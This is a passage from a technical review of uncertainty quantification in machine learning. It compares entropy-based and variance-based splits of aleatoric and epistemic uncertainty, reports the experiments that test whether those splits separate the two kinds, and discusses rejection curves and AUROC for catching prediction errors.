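Wimmer and colleagues say something similar about mutual information. They accept its values as correct and meaningful, but describe it as a measure of conflict rather than of ignorance. With the even split, a single toss reveals which coin it is, so the toss provides one bit of information about p. Under the uniform belief, a head rules out only the coin that always lands tails and changes how likely the others are, which provides 0.28 bits. Mutual information ranks the two beliefs correctly for someone deciding what to observe next, but wrongly for someone asking how much is already known about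 the coin.

A direct measure of ignorance is hard to find. The differential entropy of the belief meets the ignorance requirement because it is highest for the uniform belief, but it depends on the scale. A belief that is uniform in p is not uniform in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so someone working in log-odds would pick a different belief as the most ignorant.

The uniform belief may also represent ignorance poorly. Suppose a factory makes coins of every bias in equal numbers and someone picks one at random. The uniform belief describes both a person who knows this and a person who knows nothing about where the coin came from. For the first person, 0.72 bits is a meaningful average of the noise in the factory's coins. The second can only say that the noise lies between 0 and 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that a single probability distribution may be the wrong tool for representing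 ignorance, and mention alternatives such as *credal sets*, which are sets of distributions without weights. They concede that splitting the uncertainty is not necessarily simpler with these alternatives.

### The case against adding the two parts

Wimmer and colleagues also object to writing total uncertainty as a sum. Their argument follows someone learning about a coin:

1. Before the first toss, the person knows nothing, so ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum.
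2. If both measures use the same scale, their maximum is the same number, say 1.
3. If the total is the sum of the two parts, aleatoric uncertainty must then be 0.
4. But the coin may be fair, and a fair coin has an aleatoric uncertainty of 1 from the start.

As the tosses accumulate, epistemic uncertainty falls to zero and total uncertainty falls to the coin's true noise. The difference between them rises to the true noise. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty. Keeping the total equal to the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would mean giving up another property, such as the common scale. They mention a measure for credal sets in which epistemic uncertainty can be twice as high as aleatoric.

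The argument is valid, but its first step assumes the ignorance requirement again. Mutual information is 0.28 bits under the uniform belief rather than 1, so the argument does not apply to the entropy-based split. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not dispute that predictive entropy equals expected entropy plus mutual information.

The aleatoric part of the split, expected entropy, depends on what the person knows. A fair coin's noise is always 1 bit, but under the uniform belief its expected entropy is 0.72 bits. If the first three tosses happen to be heads, expected entropy falls to 0.60 bits, and it approaches 1 only after many more tosses. It also changed with the amount of training data in the paper's image experiments. Expected entropy is therefore an estimate of the noise that improves with knowledge, and reading it as a property of the data is most misleading when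 data is scarce.

### What label-wise variance restores

Sale and colleagues proposed label-wise variance partly in response to these criticisms. They prove in their 2023 paper that it meets more of the requirements. The table compares it with the entropy-based split.

| Requirement | Entropy-based split | Label-wise variance |
|---|---|---|
| non-negativity | met | met |
| certainty | met | met |
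| ignorance, epistemic | not met | not met |
| ignorance, total | met, but other beliefs tie | met, but other beliefs tie |
| strict spread, epistemic | met | met |
| strict spread, total | not met | not met |
| centre | met for the total, not always for the aleatoric part | met |
| shift | not met | met |

The main gain is that variance meets the shift requirement. The beliefs from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85 both have a variance of 0.0133. Sale and colleagues consider this important because the person knows p equally precisely in both cases, so a measure of knowledge should have the same value for both.

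Variance is also more reliable on the centre requirement. Suppose nine passes in ten give p = 0.57 and the tenth gives 0.07, for an average of 0.52. Lowering p by 0.02 in every pass moves the average to one half, but expected entropy, which is the noise part of predictive entropy, falls slightly, from 0.924 to 0.922 bits. With label-wise variance, the same shift raises the total and leaves the between-pass variance unchanged, so the noise part always rises.

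Noise is highest at equal class probabilities only if all classes count equally. Sale and colleagues also allow weights for cases where some classes matter more, and these move the maximum. With three classes weighted 1, 1 and 2, it lies at (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) instead of one third each. They consider this shift desirable, since equal probabilities have no special meaning when the classes differ in importance.

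Label-wise variance still fails the ignorance requirement for epistemic uncertainty. The uniform belief has a variance of 0.083, which is a third of the 0.25 variance of the even split between "always heads" and "always tails". Sale and colleagues accept this and call the requirement hard to satisfy and controversial.

According to their theorem, variance also meets the strict spread requirement, but only the epistemic part can meet it. The total variance for one class depends only on that class's average probability, so it is 0.25 for both the uniform belief and the even split, just as predictive entropy is 1 bit for both.

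The objection to addition also applies to variance because, as with entropy, the total has a fixed maximum and equals the sum of its two parts. For a fair coin, the true noise is 0.25, but the noise part is 0.167 under a uniform belief about the probability of heads.

### Requirements for regression

Bülte and colleagues adapted the requirements to regression in a 2025 preprint and published a revised version in 2026. In regression, the second-order distribution is over the parameters of the predicted distribution, such as the mean and noise variance of a Gaussian. Two requirements had to change because no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range. Epistemic uncertainty should now be highest when every parameter has infinite variance under the second-order distribution, and aleatoric uncertainty should grow with the noise variance. The preprint reports the following results.

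| Requirement | Entropy-based split | Variance-based split |
|---|---|---|
| never negative | only mutual information | met |
| epistemic part zero only if all passes are identical | met | not met |
| epistemic part highest for infinite variance | not met | met for Gaussians and some others |
| aleatoric part grows with noise variance | met for Gaussians and some others | met |
| spreading the parameters raises the epistemic part | met in the example given | not met if only the noise variances spread |
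| shifting the parameters leaves the epistemic part unchanged | not met | met for Gaussians and some others |

Because differential entropy can be negative, the total uncertainty can be smaller than its epistemic part. Adding a constant cannot fix this, because differential entropy has no lower limit. Bülte and colleagues see negative values as a major drawback, since a negative amount of uncertainty has no natural meaning.

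The variance-based measure compares only the means that the passes predict, so it misses disagreement about the noise variance. Suppose two passes both predict a mean of 0, but one predicts a noise variance of 1 and the other predicts 9. Their 95% intervals are ±1.96 and ±5.88, yet the variance-based measure is zero. In the preprint's example, a wider spread of noise variances raises the entropy-based measure from 0.0004 to 0.077, while the variance-based measure stays at zero.

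Some of the entropy failures look more like problems with the requirements than with entropy. In the shift test, the noise variances of all passes increase by the same amount, and the entropy-based measure falls from 0.0226 to 0.0010. Bülte and colleagues find this counterintuitive because they consider the passes to agree as much as before, but for most purposes the passes agree better after the shift. For example, if two passes have noise variances of 1 and 3, one interval is 73% wider than the other. Adding 10 to both variances reduces that difference to 9%.

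The requirement about infinite variance is also questionable. The preprint's counterexample compares two beliefs about the rate of an exponential distribution. One is a Pareto distribution with infinite variance and scores 0.37, and the other has finite variance and scores 0.52. But infinite variance depends only on a belief's extreme tail. Someone could be almost sure of a parameter's value to three digits and still have a belief with infinite variance, because they give enormous values a tiny probability.

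Spreading the parameters around the same average can change the total entropy, although the preprint states that it never does. The error comes from replacing the mixture with a single distribution that has averaged parameters, as the preprint's formula for Gaussian ensembles also does. For two passes with a noise variance of 1, moving the means from ±1 to ±3 raises the mixture's entropy from 1.756 to 2.108 nats. Spreading the noise variances lowers the entropy. If two passes have the same mean and their noise variances change from 2 and 2 to 1 and 3, the mixture's variance stays at 2 but its shape is no longer Gaussian, so its entropy falls. The true predictive entropy therefore fails even the weak version of the spread requirement, which the preprint says it meets.

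### Deriving the measures from a loss

Alamri and colleagues reject the method of listing requirements for uncertainty measures. They argue that the entropy and variance splits both follow from a choice of loss, so researchers should choose the loss first and accept the measures that come with it. A requirement on the measures then restricts which losses researchers can choose.

They prove that disagreement between passes stays the same under every shift only if the loss has constant curvature, as squared error does. The shift requirement therefore limits the choice to squared error or a close relative. The drawback with two classes is that squared error limits the penalty for predicting an outcome that never happens, while under the log loss that penalty can grow without bound. No loss in their framework both meets the shift requirement and has an unbounded penalty.

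The shift requirement also assumes that differences in probability are the right way to measure width. A belief ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 is as wide in probability as one ranging from 0.45 to 0.85, but their widths in log-odds are 1.69 and 1.94. Alamri and colleagues make the same point with a set of predictions over three classes. When they move the set towards a corner of the probability triangle, keeping its volume in probability fixed, its volume in log-odds coordinates grows from 0.76 to 2.2.

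Their argument explains why the measures disagree, but someone still has to choose the loss. Often the only way to choose is to ask which behaviour one wants, which the requirements were meant to settle. The argument is strong if the application determines how bad each error is, because the loss then follows from that. But if a team uses the log loss only because it trained the network with it, the resulting measure is as arbitrary as before.

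Using a different loss of this kind does not satisfy the ignorance requirement either. The disagreement is still the average of a strictly convex function minus the function's value at the average, so it is always higher for the even split than for the uniform belief. A measure of ignorance therefore has to come from outside this family.

### The expected fall in uncertainty

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) think the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are the problem. Researchers want to describe at least four things: how uncertain a prediction is, how much that uncertainty would fall with more data, how well the model performs, and how much the data itself varies. Two terms cannot cover all four, so different authors use them to mean different things.

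Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in an earlier workshop version of the paper, list the quantities that well-known papers have called aleatoric. They include the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the source of the true labels, and the expected entropy of the model. These quantities can differ greatly. If someone tosses a fair coin to estimate its bias, each toss adds one bit to the entropy of the data, while uncertainty about the bias shrinks towards zero. Parameter entropy, which some authors call epistemic, need not matter for the prediction, because many settings of a network's weights can give the same prediction.

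Their replacement starts from a decision and its loss. The uncertainty h of a prediction is the loss that the person expects, according to their own belief, after choosing the best action. Suppose the model has seen n examples and will see m more. The *expected uncertainty reduction* is

$$h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big]$$

where pₙ is the current prediction and the average runs over the data that might arrive. The table applies this to the next toss of a coin, starting from the uniform belief and using that belief to say which tosses are likely.

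| Loss | Uncertainty now | Average after one toss | Average after unlimited tosses | Total expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log loss, in bits | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| squared error | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right one | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

For the log loss, the total expected fall in uncertainty of 0.279 equals the mutual information, and for squared error the fall of 0.083 equals the variance of p. Both measures are therefore forecasts of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that these forecasts can be wrong. They prove that expected entropy is the best estimate, under squared error and the model's own belief, of the entropy that would remain. Mutual information is the corresponding estimate of the entropy that would be removed. If one estimate is too high, the other is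 too low by the same amount.

Suppose the coin is fair and the first three tosses come up heads. A model that started from the uniform belief now predicts heads with probability 0.8, and its predictive entropy is 0.72 bits. Mutual information, the "reducible" part of that entropy, is 0.12 bits, so under the model's current belief, more data should lower the entropy to 0.60 bits on average. But because the coin is fair, the entropy will rise to 1 bit as the tosses accumulate.

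Bickford Smith and colleagues think this explains why mutual information can be a poor measure of reducible uncertainty but still be useful for choosing data. They argue that it is often better understood as an approximate short-run fall in uncertainty about the parameters. For example, the 0.279 bits under the uniform belief are also the information that one toss provides about p.

The expected uncertainty reduction is clearer than the old labels because it specifies the loss and the amount of new data. For example, a team that can make only one more toss should expect its uncertainty about the following toss to fall by 0.082 bits, not 0.279. But the new definition doesn't make the estimate more accurate, because the true value depends on what data the world would produce. In practice, the user has to simulate new data from the model and retrain on it, which takes a lot of computation for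 a network and relies on the same belief that may be wrong. After three heads, the simulation would also have predicted a fall.

### Whether to keep the two labels

Alamri and colleagues agree that the formula for mutual information does not refer to learning, so the formula alone cannot make a quantity reducible. They extend the idea of reducibility from data to other resources. More computation can bring training closer to the best fit, more data can improve the fit, and a larger model can represent patterns that a small one cannot. It is therefore useful to ask which resource would reduce the uncertainty.

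They tested this on an artificial two-class problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. Logistic regression can draw only a straight boundary, and its predictions remained more uncertain than the true probabilities however much data it had. Very small neural networks had the same problem with 20,000 examples. More data did not remove this excess uncertainty, so it would count as aleatoric under the usual definition, even though making the network wider removed it. With 200 examples, the wide networks were overconfident, and more data made them more uncertain while bringing them closer to the true probabilities.

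Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) describe the same kind of error more generally in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. When a method ignores a model's systematic errors, its aleatoric estimate is too high and its epistemic estimate is too low.

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a 2026 paper, *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Alamri and colleagues, the paper argues that the distinction always depends on a stated setup that specifies whether the data, the features or the type of model may change. On this view, the counterexamples show flaws in particular mathematical formulas, not in the distinction itself.

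This defence works for the concept. The logistic regression's excess uncertainty is aleatoric if the model has to stay linear and epistemic if it may grow, without contradiction. The defence helps less in everyday practice, where software labels two numbers "aleatoric" and "epistemic" without stating a setup. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, point out that some popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other. They argue that a strict division harms many practical tasks, and prefer to describe the task and the sources of uncertainty.

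The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, because both say that how much uncertainty can be reduced depends on what is allowed to change. A reader learns little from "epistemic uncertainty of 0.3" but can check the claim that labelling 1,000 more images and retraining the same network should lower the average predictive entropy by 0.3 nats, whichever term they prefer for that uncertainty.

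## Experiments on whether the two kinds of uncertainty come apart

If the aleatoric part of a split measures noise and the epistemic part measures ignorance, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. More training data should lower only the epistemic part, because it adds knowledge without changing how random the outcomes are. Replacing some training labels with random ones should raise mainly the aleatoric part. Researchers can make both changes to an ordinary dataset without knowing the true uncertainty of any input.

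De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, explain why each part must both follow its own source and stay the same when the other source changes. Predictive entropy falls with more data and rises with label noise. Someone could therefore report it twice, once as "aleatoric" and once as "epistemic", and each copy would follow its own source even though nothing had been separated.

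The *Uncertainty Disentanglement Error* combines these conditions into one number, using lost accuracy as a stand-in for the true uncertainty. As the amount of data varies, the epistemic part should have a correlation of 1 with lost accuracy and the aleatoric part a correlation of 0. As label noise varies, the targets swap. The error is the average distance of the four correlations from their targets. Perfect separation gives 0, and using the total uncertainty for both parts gives about 0.5. The error does not measure the size of a change. A score that rises from 0.500 to 0.501 in step with lost accuracy has the same correlation as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

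### More training data

Kendall and Gal ran an early version of the data-size test in 2017. They trained a network with MC dropout to estimate depth on a quarter, half and all of a set of outdoor photographs. Between the smallest and the largest training set, average between-pass variance fell by more than half, while average noise variance hardly changed. This is the expected pattern, though they generated the passes only with MC dropout.

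Wimmer and colleagues found a different pattern with entropy. They trained on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits), and made ten passes per image with an ensemble or a Laplace approximation. The table gives average test-image scores, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the passes | Part | 1% of the data | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
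| ensemble, photographs | aleatoric | 0.710 | 0.155 | 0.048 |
| | epistemic | 0.232 | 0.152 | 0.071 |
| Laplace, photographs | aleatoric | 0.636 | 0.178 | 0.046 |
| | epistemic | 0.214 | 0.149 | 0.028 |
| ensemble, digits | aleatoric | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| | epistemic | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Laplace, digits | aleatoric | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| | epistemic | 0.766 | 0.531 | 0.072 |

In three of the four cases, the aleatoric part fell along with the epistemic part and was the larger of the two when data was scarcest. Only the Laplace approximation on digits behaved roughly as Wimmer and colleagues had expected, with a high epistemic part that shrank as data was added. Even this result may make the method look better than it is. At 1% of the data, individual passes gave nearly certain predictions that conflicted with each other, which could mean that the approximation spread the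 weights too widely.

De Jong and colleagues tested four sources of passes on four datasets: CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wine, and brain recordings. With the entropy-based split, the epistemic part fell as accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 combinations, but the aleatoric part rose in 13 of them.

Differences in training length probably explain much of this conflict. Wimmer and colleagues stopped training once the loss on held-out examples had not improved for five rounds. On photographs, their ensemble's total score with 1% of the data was 0.94, close to the maximum, so its members had apparently learned very little. De Jong and colleagues instead trained for a hundred times as many rounds on the smallest training set as on the full one, to prevent underfitting. When they kept the number of rounds fixed in a toy problem, networks trained on small datasets learned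 too simple a boundary, and the aleatoric part was too high. Long training on a few examples can instead make the expected entropy too low, because networks that memorise the examples become overconfident.

The drift reflects the passes more than the formula. Expected entropy is a forecast of the noise, and under exact Bayesian inference with a correct prior, a forecast doesn't change in a predictable direction as data accumulate. For the factory that makes coins of every bias in equal numbers, expected entropy starts at 0.72 bits. As tosses accumulate, it rises to 1 for a fair coin and falls to 0.29 for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, but its average over all the coins stays at 0.72. A steady drift across a whole test set therefore means that the passes started out too confident or too unsure. The same argument applies to average noise variance in regression.

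### More noise

Wimmer and colleagues added noise by shrinking the images. When resolution fell to 5% of the original, the ensemble's aleatoric score for digits rose from 0.005 to 0.762, while its epistemic score rose only from 0.003 to 0.006. For photographs, the aleatoric score rose from 0.048 to 0.704, while the epistemic score first rose from 0.068 to 0.114 and then fell to 0.039. With the Laplace approximation on digits, both scores rose steeply, the epistemic score from 0.062 to 0.474.

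Wimmer and colleagues did not count the ensemble's result on digits as a clean separation, although it looks like one. They thought a harder problem should raise the epistemic part somewhat, and found it suspicious that this part stayed so low while accuracy collapsed. De Jong and colleagues object to the test itself, because blurring an image may make the link between image and label more complicated as well as more random, so both sources of uncertainty can change at once. They prefer label noise, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

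In their own test, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels in steps of 10%. The aleatoric part of the entropy-based split closely tracked the amount of label noise, with average correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 depending on the source of the passes. The epistemic part was less consistent. Its correlation with lost accuracy should have been 0, but for ensembles it was 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on the brain recordings.

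The target of 0 is debatable, because noisy labels carry less information. Suppose a model estimates the probability p of a class from n labels of similar inputs. The variance of that estimate is about p(1 − p)/n. With 100 labels it is 0.0005 for p = 0.95, and 0.0021 if label noise brings p down to 0.7. The model really does know the probability less precisely. Mutual information, however, is roughly the variance divided by 2p(1 − p), so

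$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{2n}$$

This is 0.005 nats in both cases. An ideal learner would therefore pass the label-noise test with mutual information and fail it with variance.

De Jong and colleagues' largest experiment fits this for variance. They trained ensembles of three networks on ImageNet with four amounts of data and four levels of label noise, and compared three ways to split the uncertainty. The correlations below are absolute values, and both would ideally be 0.

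| Epistemic measure | Epistemic part as label noise varies | Aleatoric part as data varies | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutual information | 0.015 | 0.947 | 0.248 |
| between-pass variance | 0.635 | 0.953 | 0.407 |
| pairwise KL divergence | 0.687 | 0.953 | 0.419 |

The calculation does not explain the poor result for pairwise KL divergence, which is about twice the mutual information when the passes give similar predictions. The divergence's sensitivity to very small probabilities may be responsible. The correlation of 0.015 for mutual information should be treated with some caution, because it comes from four points in a single run. A score that rises and then falls, as the ensemble's did on shrunken photographs, can also have a correlation near zero.

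### Correlation from input to input

Researchers can also test, without changing the training data, whether the two parts, expected entropy and mutual information, rank test inputs differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) did this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* for twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, including MC dropout, the Laplace approximation and an ensemble of five models. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. They conclude that the two parts capture largely the same thing.

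De Jong and colleagues reply that correlated estimates can be correct. If the ambiguous images in a dataset are also the ones the network knows least about, accurate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty will be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues had already considered this possibility, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data. They took disagreement among human annotators as the true noise and correlated it with each method's epistemic estimate. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, far below the correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. This is good evidence that much of the correlation between the estimates comes from the estimation methods rather than the data. But annotator disagreement is a coarse measure with many ties, which lowers any correlation with it, so accurate estimates could still have a correlation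 above 0.45.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of a single ordinary network and the *Mahalanobis* score, which measures how far an input's internal activations lie from those of the training classes. A low correlation is weak evidence on its own, because random numbers would also correlate weakly with entropy. The Mahalanobis score did detect corrupted images and was unrelated to annotator disagreement, but it had an advantage in detecting corruption because they had tuned it on the same kind.

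Some of the coupling in the entropy-based split results from arithmetic alone. The next table is for two classes and two passes, with one pass's logit gap 1 above the average gap and the other's 1 below. Only the average changes from row to row, so the passes always differ by the same amount before the softmax.

| Average logit gap | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance of the probability | Variance of the logit gap |
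|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.582 | 0.111 | 0.053 | 1 |

Expected entropy, mutual information and the variance of the probability all rank the four inputs in the same order, because the softmax shrinks the differences between confident forward passes. If most images in a test set are easy, this effect alone will produce a high correlation between the measures.

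When the data are very noisy, the coupling reverses, because predictive entropy has a maximum. With two classes the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so an expected entropy of 0.65 nats leaves at most 0.043 nats for mutual information. De Jong and colleagues built an artificial example in which two classes overlapped on the right of a plane but not on the left. Mutual information was high in the empty region to the left of the training points and low in the equally empty region to the right.

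Aldomà and colleagues observed the coupling in an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mix of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Average mutual information rose steadily with expected entropy, roughly along a logarithmic curve. They point out that both quantities are non-linear functions of the same predictions, so one can change with the other even though they add up exactly to the total predictive entropy.

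They also varied the share of house numbers. As it increased, the average mutual information at a given expected entropy fell. The ensemble members therefore disagreed less about a house number than about a photograph with the same expected entropy, which is the reverse of what an epistemic score should show. This is stronger evidence against the split than the correlation, because a shared cause in the data cannot explain it. The cause could still be that the members make the same mistakes, rather than a flaw in the formula.

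### The same formula with different passes

The same uncertainty formula can give different results depending on how the forward passes are produced. Inoshita and Ueno (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, using short online comments that several annotators had labeled by emotion. They trained only a last layer on top of a fixed language model, then checked whether emotions with a high average expected entropy were also the ones that annotators disagreed about. The rank correlation was 0.25 with MC dropout, 0.29 with an ensemble of five, and 0.49 with 30 weight samples collected while moving through weight space.

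With only 23 emotions to rank, the 95% interval for the best method ran from 0.10 to 0.78. All these networks were trained on the annotators' vote shares, yet networks trained only on the majority label did better with every source of passes, reaching 0.56 with the weight samples. Annotator disagreement is an imperfect target, since, as de Jong and colleagues note, people may disagree about a face or a sentence because it is hard to read rather than because the answer is random.

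Fine-tuning a pretrained network makes separation worse. De Jong and colleagues took one network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned three copies of it on CIFAR-10. The copies hardly disagreed, and the error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. Using the total uncertainty as the estimate of both parts would have given a slightly lower error than 0.545. The aleatoric part now fell with more data, as it had for Wimmer and colleagues. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may also have affected the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues, who started from pretrained networks.

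In a network with dropout after every convolutional layer, de Jong and colleagues got the lowest error at a dropout rate of 0.6. However, accuracy began to fall above 0.5, so they would choose 0.5 instead.

In the most direct contrast, Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell upright rectangles from flat ones, then showed them shapes closer and closer to a square. Most of the added uncertainty was aleatoric under the ensemble and epistemic under the Laplace approximation. They had expected aleatoric uncertainty to rise and judged the ensemble's behaviour to be roughly right. But the label of a near-square still follows exactly from its height and width, and the training set contained only clearly upright or clearly flat shapes. More examples near the boundary would remove the uncertainty, so the Laplace approximation arguably gave the better answer. Such a test cannot settle which method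 is right without agreement on which kind of uncertainty an input has.

### Does variance separate better?

Most of this evidence concerns entropy. The main test of a variance-based split in classification uses Kendall and Gal's design, in which the network outputs a mean and a variance for each logit. De Jong and colleagues compared the variance-based split with the entropy-based one, averaging the error over their four datasets.

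| Source of the passes | Entropy-based split | Logit-variance split |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect (drops single weights) | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout (samples weights from learned bell curves) | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| ensemble of ten | 0.434 | 0.590 |

The entropy-based split did better than the logit-variance split in 15 of 16 combinations of method and dataset. The logit-variance split was no better than reporting total uncertainty for both parts, and its epistemic part rose with label noise in almost all cases. De Jong and colleagues call ensembles the best source of forward passes, although Flipout has the lowest average in their results.

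This is weaker evidence against variance than it seems, because the scores in the comparison are not variances. The procedure samples logits using the between-pass variance as their spread, and the epistemic score is the entropy of the averaged softmax outputs. If two classes have equal average logits and the passes agree perfectly, the spread is zero, but the softmax still gives (0.5, 0.5) and an "epistemic" entropy of 0.693 nats. Label noise pulls the average logits together, so this score must rise. The variance of the logit gap would not have this problem, but neither label-noise experiment measured it.

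In regression, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori compared dropout, DropConnect, Flipout and ensembles in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They drew 1,000 points from a wavy curve for inputs between 0 and 10, with noise that grew with the input, and examined predictions for inputs up to 15. The standard deviation of the true noise at 15 is about 1.5 times that at 10. Ensembles and Flipout predicted a constant noise variance beyond the training range, while a single plain network continued the upward trend. Dropout and DropConnect showed too much between-pass variance where data was plentiful. Training with β-NLL instead of Gaussian NLL made the ensemble's between-pass variance grow outside the training range, as it should.

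Valdenegro-Toro and Mori conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty interact, because the choice of method also affected the estimated noise variance. But they judged plots by eye and varied neither the amount of data nor the noise, so the experiment shows that the estimates differ between methods, but not that the two kinds of uncertainty interact. They also tested photographs of faces, each of which ten people had labelled with an emotion. For the five most ambiguous photographs, the aleatoric probabilities mostly resembled the annotators' votes.

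Valdenegro-Toro and Mori found that Flipout had almost no epistemic uncertainty in either of their tasks, even on faces it got wrong, and they advise against using it to separate the two kinds. Yet Flipout had the lowest average error in de Jong and colleagues' experiments. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori applied it to several layers without a prior, while de Jong and colleagues applied it near the output with a prior. The error measure used by de Jong and colleagues also ignores the size of the scores, so an epistemic score near zero can still do well if it moves in the right direction.

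There is no good evidence that variance separates the two sources of uncertainty better than entropy. In classification, mutual information has performed better under label noise, partly because the test suits it. In regression, Kendall and Gal's data-size results favour variance, but they come only from dropout, and there are no regression benchmarks equivalent to the large ones for classification. Mucsányi and colleagues say they studied only classification because it was the only setting where they had large datasets with several human labels per input.

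A regression test with label noise would also need a different criterion for the epistemic part. The variance of an average estimated from n measurements is σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance, so a correct between-pass variance should rise in proportion to σ². If the test instead required the epistemic part to stay constant, Verdoja and Kyrki's simple dropout network would score well, even though its between-pass variance grew far less than the noise in its targets.

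## Using the scores to catch errors, spot unfamiliar inputs and choose data to label

Scores can be useful even if they don't separate noise in the data from uncertainty that more training data could reduce. Engineers mostly use them to rank inputs, in order to find predictions that are probably wrong, inputs unlike the training data, or examples worth labelling. Each use has its own test of success, and a score that does well on one test can do badly on another.

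### Rejection curves and AUROC

To catch errors, a system ranks its predictions by uncertainty and sends the most uncertain ones to a person. An *accuracy–rejection curve* plots the accuracy on the remaining predictions against the share sent to the person. Suppose a network classifies ten images and gets two wrong, the ones with the highest and fourth-highest uncertainty. Sending the most uncertain image to a person raises accuracy on the rest from 80% to about 89%, and sending the four most uncertain raises it to 100%.

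| Predictions rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the rest | 80% | 89% | 88% | 86% | 100% |

Rejecting at random would leave the accuracy at 80% on average. With a perfect score, the accuracy would reach 100% after two rejections. The average height of the curve summarises it in one number.

The other common summary is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of wrong predictions that a threshold flags against the share of correct ones it flags, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a wrong and a correct prediction, and the wrong one has the higher score in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The same calculation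 can measure how well the scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

The rejection curve and the AUROC can both mislead. A rejection curve is high for any accurate network, even with random scores, so it is only useful for comparing scores for the same network. The AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, but the work of checking flagged predictions does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, and a threshold flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions. The person checking would receive 1,070 cases, of which only 80 are errors.

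### Which score catches classification errors

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that the score should match the loss the user cares about, and they prove this for rejection. The area under a loss–rejection curve is the mean loss on the kept predictions, averaged over all rejection rates. A prediction ranked as more certain is kept at more rejection rates, so its loss contributes to more of these means. The expected area is therefore smallest when predictions with lower expected loss are ranked as more certain.

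The total uncertainty for a given loss is the expected loss under the class probabilities averaged over the passes. If every error counts equally, this is one minus the highest averaged probability. For the log loss it is predictive entropy, and for the Brier score it is the sum of p̄(1 − p̄) over the classes, where p̄ is the averaged probability of each class.

The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others. Suppose missing a tumour has a loss of 20 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For a scan with a tumour probability of 0.04, the better answer is "healthy", with an expected loss of 0.8. For a scan with a probability of 0.4, it is "tumour", with an expected loss of 0.6. The first scan should go to a doctor before the second because its expected loss is higher, even though its predictive entropy is lower (0.168 nats against 0.673).

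Mutual information has no such justification here, because it leaves out the noise. If all passes give (0.5, 0.5), the prediction is wrong half the time, but its mutual information is zero, so the system would keep the prediction. Hofman and colleagues therefore question the common practice of judging epistemic scores by rejection curves. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) instead compares epistemic scores with the calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

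The theorem assumes that the averaged probabilities are right, so it needs testing. Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict the type of forest on a plot of land. For each of the three losses, the matching total score gave the best curve, and its advantage was clearest when every error counted equally. On CIFAR-10 the curves were much closer. When the network is uncertain about a photograph, it usually splits the probability between only two classes, and with two classes all three scores give the same ranking. Sale and colleagues likewise found that predictive entropy and summed variance gave nearly identical curves for a five-member ensemble on CIFAR-10.

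Schweighofer and colleagues measured how much the choice between entropy-based scores matters. They used ensembles of ten networks on four image datasets, predicted with the ensemble average, and kept between 50% and 100% of the predictions. The table gives the average accuracy over these cut-offs.

| Score used for ranking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| random order | 83.02% |
| pairwise KL divergence | 89.78% |
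| mutual information | 90.07% |
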